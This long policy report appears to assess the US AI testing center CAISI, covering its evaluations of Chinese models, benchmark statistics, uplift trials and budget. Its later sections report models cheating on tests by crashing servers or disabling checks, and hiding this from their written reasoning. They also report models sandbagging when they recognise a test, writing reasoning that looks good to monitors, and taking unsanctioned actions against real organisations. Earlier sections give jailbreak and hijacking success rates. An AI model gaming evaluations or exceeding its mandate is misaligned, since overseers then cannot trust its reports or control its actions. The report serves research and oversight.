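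Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the center published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. This comparison calls for more caution than the center's ranking because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks.

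Two other evaluators estimated similar lags, of months rather than years. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models in 2025 and shorter ones by July 2026, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps, by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The three evaluators' figures cover different models and tests, and are too rough to settle whether the gap was still closing by the autumn.

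### Cost, security and political bias

The center's finding on the relative cost of American and DeepSeek models reversed within a year. In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. In April 2026 the center compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

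This result depends on the capability finding. GPT-5.4 mini is a suitable comparison if one accepts the center's overall scores of 749 for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for DeepSeek V4. A buyer who trusted DeepSeek's own benchmarks would compare V4 with Opus 4.6 instead, and would probably see a larger saving.

The center tested models' security against hijacking, in which an outsider tries to make an AI agent act against its user, and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the model's refusals. In the 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported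 that DeepSeek's V3.1 produced phishing e-mails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. All of these tests took place in simulations.

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. The center tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. An adaptive automated attacker needed more attempts against it than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the center added a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive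 biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

The July tests compared the models as users would get them. The American models ran with their developers' filters switched on, as the public has them. The Chinese models ran on the center's own servers with no filters added, as they would for someone who downloads them. This is a sensible test of the products, but it doesn't separate how well a model's training holds up from how much the filters contribute. The results also may not apply to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, which the center did not test. Refusal rates under prompting alone understate how easily people could misuse the Chinese models, as they do for any open-weight model.

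To test for political bias, the center asked the DeepSeek models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In the later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which used more questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing it only in English would have missed most of the problem. Both tests cover only one government's talking points, so they cannot support a general ranking of models by political neutrality. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no test of political bias.

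The center also tracks how widely people use Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking had only about 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in the same period, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Gpt-oss therefore had at least roughly twice R1's early downloads, so an American open-weight model was competing well at that point.

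### What the record shows about American models

Government test results for American models are scattered through the reports on Chinese ones. Together they form a partial evaluation of the American models' hacking ability in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the center's difficult hacking exercises and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview led by more than 16 points on ExploitBench. After testers switched off the filters used in the public versions, the strongest models could usually take over a simulated company network without human help. If the center had opened a report on American models with that result, it would probably have attracted more notice than anything the center wrote about Kimi K3.

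These figures show that by July 2026 the center had the data for a public report on what American models can do in cyberspace. It had run Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters disabled, which requires the developers' cooperation, and it put an error margin on every score. It does rely on British work, since its agent tests run in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and the simulated network also came from UK AISI's testing. Still, no such report exists, more likely because of confidentiality or a policy choice than a lack of skill.

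NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations covers all completed evaluations, whether or not they were published. When NIST gave the figure in May 2026, the center had published about five reports: the two joint tests of 2024 and the evaluations of DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It has since published evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and its news list shows no model evaluations after those. NIST didn't define what counts as one evaluation. The first DeepSeek report involved seven models, and the ability scale for DeepSeek V4 used results for 35, so a count that included comparison runs could come close to 40. The figure is decent evidence that the center has been busy, but outsiders can't use it to judge the quality of the unpublished work.

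The center's work may also appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests behind its release. OpenAI and Anthropic can credit outside testers there, but the amount of space they give to CAISI and to UK AISI is weak evidence of how skilled each one is. The developer writes the card and chooses which findings to repeat. CAISI and UK AISI also work under separate agreements, may see different versions of a model, and may have different rules about what they let a company print. If CAISI did some of its testing in a classified setting, the developer would probably credit it briefly or not at all, even if the work was excellent.

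A detailed credit to the testers is more informative than a missing one, because it shows that they found something specific. The clearest public examples are the two posts OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 about their security work with both institutes. The companies had already made improvements by then, which made the work easy to publicize. A company would be less likely to publish a finding that it disputed or had not fixed.

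### What the government has not tested in public

The published findings barely cover whether a model deceives its users, sabotages work it has been given or acts outside its instructions, partly because NIST directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". CAISI came closest to a behavioural finding when it searched its logs of the 40 Cybench exercises. It found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one, and it identified no such case among the other models, which included Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Four cases are too few to rank developers, but they show that a capability test can produce evidence of behaviour it wasn't designed to measure.

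UK AISI disclosed a much more serious example in August. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests, and it changed its evaluation procedures as a result. It isn't publicly known whether CAISI has seen anything similar. But in autumn 2026 it published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, so it evidently regards such incidents as a practical problem.

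Confidentiality is a less convincing explanation for the missing results on deception and loss of control than for any missing results on hacking. The center's published cyber scores show that it can test for hacking, and it is reasonable to assume that it does more such testing in private. It has published no comparable test of deception or loss of control, which is equally compatible with a substantial classified programme and with none at all.

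The center's remit includes biology and chemistry, but it has published little on either. Its biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether anyone could do harm with them. The center has published no trial of uplift and no results on chemical weapons. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also don't describe any search for backdoors, although looking for them in foreign models is one of the center's tasks.

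Some of this restraint is sensible, because revealing which dangerous questions a model answers correctly would help people who want to cause harm. The center already partly avoids this problem by keeping its biology questions private and publishing how often each model answers them. It could also report correctness, but only by how a model compares with earlier ones.

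## How far can the measurements be trusted?

CAISI's published measurements are good enough to rank models roughly, but they support much weaker conclusions about how dangerous a model is. Part of the reason is specific to the government. CAISI isn't known to have access to closed models' reasoning, and it has published no uplift trials. But most of the difficulties affect every evaluator, including the companies, and more money for CAISI would reduce them only gradually.

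The center's own staff describe AI measurement as a young science. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their open questions include how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and when evaluators can rely on one AI system to grade another. Other governments are no further along. A network of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). CAISI has written that the network's earlier, preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts. CAISI is not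 a neutral judge of that, but its published work on statistics and on cheating suggests that its methods are not behind those of the other members.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

When a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the figure could describe its performance on those particular questions or its expected performance on the much larger class of similar questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". A buyer or an official usually wants to know the generalized accuracy, because the model will be used on questions outside the test.

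The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but its uncertainty differs. A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let p be its chance of success on a question, which varies from question to question, and suppose that it makes k attempts at each of n questions. Then

variance for benchmark accuracy = mean of p(1 − p) ÷ nk

variance for generalized accuracy = (variance of p between questions) ÷ n + mean of p(1 − p) ÷ nk

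and the 95% interval is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the score. Extra attempts reduce the part that comes from the model's inconsistency. They do nothing about the luck of which questions got into the test, and only more questions can reduce that.

Suppose that an evaluator has 40 agent tasks, and that the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average is 50%, with these margins:

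| Attempts at each task | Margin for these 40 tasks | Margin for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±9 points | ±15 points |
| 10 | ±3 points | ±13 points |

Ten times the computing power gives a precise score on the 40 tasks and hardly any more knowledge about other tasks.

With one attempt per question and simple random sampling, the formula for generalized accuracy reduces to 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the overall score. A model that gets 67% of 600 questions right has a margin of error of about 4 points. A model that completes 50% of 40 agent tasks has a margin of about 15 points. To reduce that to 4 points, the evaluator would need about 600 tasks, each of which might take an agent hours. If two models each attempt the 40 tasks once, their overall scores would have to differ by more than 20 points for a simple comparison to be conclusive, although comparing the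 models task by task usually reduces the difference needed.

Evaluators who use the simple formula for benchmark accuracy report too wide a margin of error, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains. It is a worse mistake to calculate the narrower margin and then use it to support claims about general ability, because differences between models will look more certain than they are. The researchers tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

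The researchers also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a technique common in other fields but used by few AI evaluators. A simple version uses the same formula as the scale behind CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 lagged by eight months, and treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Because every AI model's answers help estimate how hard the questions are, the method gets more information out of the same data. On GPQA-Diamond, it produced scores similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy.

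The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions. If half of a benchmark's questions are trivial and the rest nearly impossible, a bell curve describes their difficulty badly and the margin may be too small. Unlike simple averaging, the method offers some ways to check this. It can also expose problems with the questions. For example, GPQA-Diamond's difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the AI models.

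Models can also have the same average score on two tests but be unreliable in different ways. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a test of logical fallacies. On the word problems, their answers were more consistent when a question was repeated, and their failures were more concentrated in particular questions. An office that knew which questions these were could avoid giving them to the model, which is much harder when the model answers the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Researchers on agent reliability raised their findings with NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft on benchmark practice.

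All these margins assume that the questions are a fair sample of something people care about. Benchmark designers often choose questions because they are available and easy to mark, and formulas for sampling error can't correct for that. They also can't correct for a tester who tried too little, or for a model that had been trained on the answers, cheated or recognised the test.

### Weak elicitation

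Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have to remove restrictions that limit its performance. In its cyber tests, UK AISI has given models internet access and had the developers' safety filters switched off, and it describes these settings as common practice in frontier evaluations. These settings can be dangerous, as the models' unsanctioned actions during the institute's tests showed. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but may lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do.

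CAISI has faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Its rules for CVE-Bench, the test on flaws in web applications, used to forbid models from looking up more information about a flaw. Staff later decided that this was too strict, because a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and inspect it. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new rule, which allows the source code but not published analyses of the flaw. Scores from before the change may therefore understate what some models could do.

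Evaluators also use different settings, and readers seldom see the differences. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a test on faults in open-source software, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI staff discovered this by reading transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setting was preferred. Two laboratories could therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same test without either being wrong.

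Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on capability, so the practical approach is to keep increasing the time and computing power until the score stops rising. The government is at a disadvantage here because a developer knows its model better than any outsider and usually has far more computers. CAISI can ask a cooperative American company whether a low score reflects a bad setting, but it probably can't ask DeepSeek. Any resulting error would make Chinese models look weaker than they are, although CAISI reduced this risk for DeepSeek V4 by reproducing one of the company's own scores.

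### Leaked and worn-out questions

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. A model that has seen an answer in training can repeat it without having the skill the question is meant to test. Outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell how much of a score comes from memory. Keller, Steed and Bergman list this overlap between benchmarks and training data as an unsolved problem.

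Models can also look answers up during a test, and this is easier to measure. Scale AI found models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST's *Background*, part of its work on cheating. Blocking a website is simple, but it doesn't remove answers a model has already learned in training.

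The usual defence is to keep the questions private. In July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). CAISI's PortBench is private too. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they never see. SWE-bench's logs are public, so after users discovered that agents could find future versions of the code in a project's history, other people went back through the logs to see how far this had affected the published rankings. NIST suggests a compromise in which evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of a test and keep the rest secret.

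Even a secret test becomes less informative as models improve. On the ability scale CAISI uses, a model whose ability is 4 units above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 98% of the time, and a model 5 units above does so 99% of the time. That difference is too small to detect with a hundred such questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. They also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing questions that are hard even for specialists, which requires expensive specialist time.

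### Models that cheat

CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI distinguishes between finding the solution somewhere it shouldn't be available and exploiting a weakness in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling the checks a program has to pass.

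The center searched its old evaluation logs for both. On its internal version of CVE-Bench, in at least 4.8% of the logs, a model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The corresponding figure was 0.3% on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for switching off checks. These figures are all lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

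An error of up to 5 points won't overturn a 30-point lead, but it could easily change the order of two models that are 3 points apart. This is especially likely because some models cheat more than others, which makes the models that keep to the spirit of the task look less able.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured the problem, which NIST describes, by rewriting common benchmarks so that no honest solution existed. Any model that passed must therefore have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. If that pattern holds, scores will become less reliable as models improve, unless evaluators get better at closing loopholes.

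UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate isn't comparable with CAISI's 4.8%, because UK AISI looks for actions outside the scope of the task, while CAISI counted only successes that resulted from cheating, mostly by older models.

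Asking models about their cheating is of limited use. When the institute did so afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a tester who reads only the reasoning will miss some cases.

CAISI instead has several AI models review the full record of what an agent did, with the intended solution for comparison. Its staff began with reviewers that flagged too much, then checked the flagged cases by hand and refined the criteria. The center now runs coding tests entirely offline, and in cyber tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites. These measures are sensible, but they work best against tricks that someone has already thought of, and someone has to measure the AI reviewers'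 error rates. The center published this work in late 2025, months before the British results, so a lack of skill doesn't seem to be the problem here.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes two possible effects. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the model might deliberately do badly, because a high score could lead to retraining or prevent its release. In a test of how it tends to behave, it might act more honestly or cooperatively than it would with real users.

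The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers locate the internal activity that corresponds to suspecting a test, suppress it and watch what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes results in which the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as would be expected if the suspicion had been restraining it. The speaker cautions that questions about cause and effect remain. Suppressing internal activity could also plausibly disturb the model's behaviour in other ways.

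Models' awareness of being tested also seems to grow as a by-product of ordinary training. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic reported that this awareness increased steadily in Opus 4.5 during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The overview also says that Anthropic accidentally applied training pressure to the written reasoning of two later models, Mythos and Opus 4.7. This may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor, so they could mention tests less often while being just as aware of them.

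Test awareness casts more doubt on some of CAISSI's published results than on others. A model can't fake a working attack on a browser, so the hacking successes stand whether or not the model knew it was being tested. A failure or a refusal is more ambiguous. For example, the center's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests might not hold for requests that look less like a test. If CAISSI began testing for deception or sabotage, test awareness could undermine most of its findings, because the evidence would consist largely of a model behaving well.

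*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, discusses three remedies. Evaluators can make tests resemble real use, developers can limit what models learn about evaluations in training, and researchers can suppress models' awareness of being tested. Any tester with enough time and data from real use can attempt realistic tests. Only the developer controls training, and suppression requires access to the model's internal workings, which CAISI is known to have only for open-weight models. CAISI is therefore better placed to study suppression in open-weight Chinese models than in closed American ones. Nobody has a dependable solution to evaluation awareness yet. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has urged NIST to help develop methods for dealing with it.

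### How an uplift study works

Everything so far concerns what a model does on its own. An uplift study measures what people can do with it, and the most convincing kind is a randomised trial:

1. The researchers choose a task and decide in advance what counts as success.
2. They recruit people with the background that interests them, such as novices without laboratory training.
3. They assign each person at random either to a group that uses the model or to a control group that works with other tools.
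4. Both groups get the same instructions and time, and graders mark the results without knowing who had the model.
5. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results, with a margin of error.

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so without random assignment, researchers could credit the model with skill that its users already had.

A trial with 40 people in each group is usually too small to detect even a doubling of novices' success rate from 15% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, a trial would need about 120 people in each group. A developer may therefore truthfully report "no significant uplift" from a small trial even if its model doubles the success rate.

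What a trial measures depends on the control group's tools. It measures what AI adds if the group has only a search engine, but if the group also has last year's best open-weight model, it measures what the new model adds to something anyone can already download. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, favours measuring the additional risk over the tools that an attacker already has. That seems right for a decision about releasing one model. But if every new model adds a little to the one before, each trial could show only a small uplift even as the total becomes large, so evaluators should occasionally also run a trial in which the control group has only a search engine.

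*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of this kind on computer-based biology tasks, run with researchers from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with AI models consistently outperformed novices who had only the internet, and on several benchmarks they also outperformed trained experts. The results are strong evidence that AI helps people with biology work done on a computer.

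The measurements are weaker evidence about weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that one of the main barriers for novices is a lack of skill in carrying out complex procedures. Only a laboratory trial can show how much a model's explanations help novices overcome that barrier, and such a trial requires benches, supervisors and a harmless task similar enough to the dangerous one. Keller, Steed and Bergman list reproducible trials of this sort as an open problem.

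It is also hard to keep trials current as new models are released. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies and describes some emerging solutions. One is a shared library of standard tasks, so that teams don't have to invent their own. Another is keeping fixed versions of the testing setup, which makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

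CAISSI is working on common practices. On 24 November 2026 it released the first public draft of NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for public comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Whatever the final version recommends, trials will be hard to compare unless researchers report the control group's tools, the participants' experience and the smallest effect the trial could have detected. The practices could be useful well beyond weapons research, because CAISSI also uses "uplift" for gains in workers' productivity, which researchers can measure in much the same way with far fewer safety precautions.

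### DualChem and private test builders

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as molecular design and synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts put the questions together and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

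More surprisingly, the models answered most of the questions they recognised as possibly dual-use. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the questions are deliberately ambiguous and chemists ask similar ones for good reasons. But Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that her team would have expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, and saw no such relationship. That is harder to excuse, because it suggests that the models' refusals do little to separate risky questions from useful ones, at least as Scale's experts judged them.

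Accuracy on a set of questions can't establish how much uplift a novice gets, though Sehwag also described the project as a study of that. A novice may not make much progress if a third of a model's answers are wrong and the novice can't tell which. DualChem is better evidence about the models' knowledge and refusals than about what anyone could make with their help.

The partnership clearly helps CAISI, a small center that could hardly produce large tests in every field by itself. Scale already had the people and systems to build such a test, while the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, said the questions were new to the models and the data had been kept from them.

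The government is a potential customer for Scale, so the company also has a commercial interest in officials wanting more benchmarks. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field officials care about, to give them "a true governmentwide testing capacity". He may be right, but the first benchmark appeared about 20 months after the cooperative research agreement of February 2025. The center's reorganisation may have caused some of the delay, but the timing gives little support to his claim that Scale could easily build more.

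The direction of any bias is hard to guess. A company that sells evaluations benefits when worrying results lead officials to order more. But Scale also sells to the private sector, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a large minority stake in it in 2025. These ties could give Scale reasons to evaluate some developers leniently. Neither interest shows that DualChem is flawed. CAISI also has partners with different incentives, such as the nonprofit OpenMined, and has built its own tests.

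Fenkell himself said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. To do that properly, CAISSI needs its own copy of the questions, answers and grading software, along with chemists who don't work for Scale. Even a small check would be useful. If independent chemists reviewed 100 of the 600 questions, chosen at random, and found no mistakes in the answers, CAISSI could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the answers were wrong.

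## How much money and how many people does the work have?

Congress has given CAISI about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, and a loan raised its funding to about $15 million in fiscal 2026. That probably pays for between 20 and 40 people, who have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, Chinese models and the security of AI agents. They have had no permanent director since July 2026. Their British counterparts have roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. More money would let CAISI test more models and test each one more thoroughly, but some of its problems have little to do with money.

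### The budget year by year

A federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026. The center's own funding is part of the much larger sum that NIST spends on AI, and the two are easy to confuse.

| Fiscal year | Congress's allocation to CAISSI | Loan to CAISSI | All of NIST's AI work, including CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | About $5 million | $51 million |
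| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | $56 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | None known | $73 million |

The center received its first $10 million in fiscal 2024 and the same amount in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Under President Biden, NIST (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI research, testing and standards in fiscal 2025, but the center's allocation didn't change. A year later, under President Trump, NIST (2025) proposed cuts to its programmes and no increases.

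For fiscal 2026, Congress capped the center's funding in an explanatory statement, which tells agencies how to divide their money. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a publication on federal spending, told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" on the center. NIST could have given the center less than $10 million and still followed the instruction. Mistaking the $55 million for the center's budget would overstate it more than fivefold. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress who wanted more money for NIST, also keeps the two figures separate.

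The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the government. It was worth $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, so most estimates add $5 million to each year's funding. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the loan had a narrower purpose than the center's present mission. It was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice, which covers the core testing work but probably not tasks such as representing American interests abroad.

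The loan is also harder to trace in official accounts than the appropriation. NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show $4.3 million from the General Services Administration, which manages the fund, for "IT modernization". This may be the first instalment, but the accounts don't name the loan, and they list no such transfer for 2026. The $15 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the center's annual funding, but it is less certain than the $10 million.

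### The 2027 request

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration requested $16 million for the center on top of its $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, gives the total as $28 million. The difference probably comes from how the two documents treat inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but the submission counts almost $1 million of that as an adjustment for inflation. The slides seem to add the full $17 million to the center's base.

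The administration requested an increase for only one NIST programme, AI. The request would cut the agency's budget by 28%, excluding projects picked by members of Congress. Biotechnology would lose 35%, which could hurt the center if it needs NIST's biologists to help design tests or check answers.

Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, about $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 and slightly less than the administration had requested, so an increase for CAISI would have to come out of other research. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to fund.

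The government is currently running on a stopgap funding measure that expires on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the most likely outcome is another stopgap, until February or March. Stopgaps generally keep agencies at existing funding levels. The White House has requested some exceptions, and those Trapnell names include missile defence and wildfire suppression but not AI testing.

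CAISI may spend half of fiscal 2027 with less money than in fiscal 2026. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless the center saved some of it or NIST found a replacement, its funding fell by about a third in October.

### What the money buys

With the extra $16 million in the 2027 request, NIST would create 34 positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people working all year. None of the job titles mentions biology or chemistry, although the two "physical scientists" could be chemists.

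Salaries and benefits make up only about $5.1 million, or 32%, of the increase. Another $3 million would go to research contracts and $2.1 million to other services from outside the government. NIST also listed about $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges, and $1.8 million for equipment. The submission has no separate line for computing, which could fall under several of these categories.

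Dividing the $16 million by 34 positions gives about $470,000 for each. IFP arrived at a similar figure by another route. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000 for each employee, once benefits and support are included. It then added 10% for other overheads, and budgeted 10% of the resulting sum for contractors and grants and 8% for computing. That comes to about $454,000 a person. Applied to the center's possible budgets, IFP's proportions give:

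| Annual budget | Staff | Contractors and grants | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | 33 | $1.3 million | $1.0 million |
| $27 million | 59 | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |

These are rough figures based on a typical division of the money, and the center's actual spending may differ, but they suggest how quickly serious tests would use it up. In July, British and American testers allowed a model 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated company network. At an average of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost $500. Ten such attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $200,000 per model, so a computing budget of $0.7 million would pay for testing three models a year. Developers may let the center use their models for free, but it still needs to rent or borrow chips to run Chinese models.

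Uplift trials would be expensive too. A trial large enough to detect a rise in novices' success rate from 15% to 30% needs about 240 people. If pay, supervision and materials came to $5,000 per person, the trial would cost $1.2 million, more than the whole allowance for contractors and grants in a $10 million budget. The center could run one by giving up something else or sharing the cost with another agency, but it could hardly run one for every new model.

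Secure space is the least affordable item. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger center with computers that could withstand attacks by a hostile state. The center would need these computers to hold model weights and run tests with nuclear weapons data. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models in 2024. Yet it estimates that setting up the whole center would cost $155 million to $275 million. Even the lower figure exceeds 15 years of CAISI's present appropriation.

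A smaller center could use a more modest facility, but a secure one would still be expensive, even with few users. Borrowing space from the Energy Department's laboratories, which the memo suggests as an interim measure, looks much more realistic.

### A few dozen people

NIST doesn't appear to publish a headcount for CAISI. All of NIST's AI work had 93 positions in fiscal 2026, which sets a rough upper limit. The center's base funding of $11 million is about a fifth of the budget for that work, so it would have about 18 positions if staff were divided in the same proportion. The IFP figures suggest 22 to 33. The best estimate seems to be 20 to 40 people, allowing for contractors and staff on loan from other agencies.

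The center's staff are spread thinly. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) divided the center's testing into four lines: general capabilities, national security risks, rapid evaluation of Chinese models, and the security of AI agents. If 30 people worked only on these, each line would have seven or eight on average. The national security line alone covers cyber, chemistry and biology, so a whole field may depend on two or three specialists. The center also has to write guidelines, deal with companies and coordinate other agencies. With so few people, one resignation can end a line of work, or at least delay it for months.

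The center has lost staff, though ABC News did not report how many. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would also leave, to join the White House. If they did, those three departures could amount to a tenth of the staff and a larger share of the experienced people.

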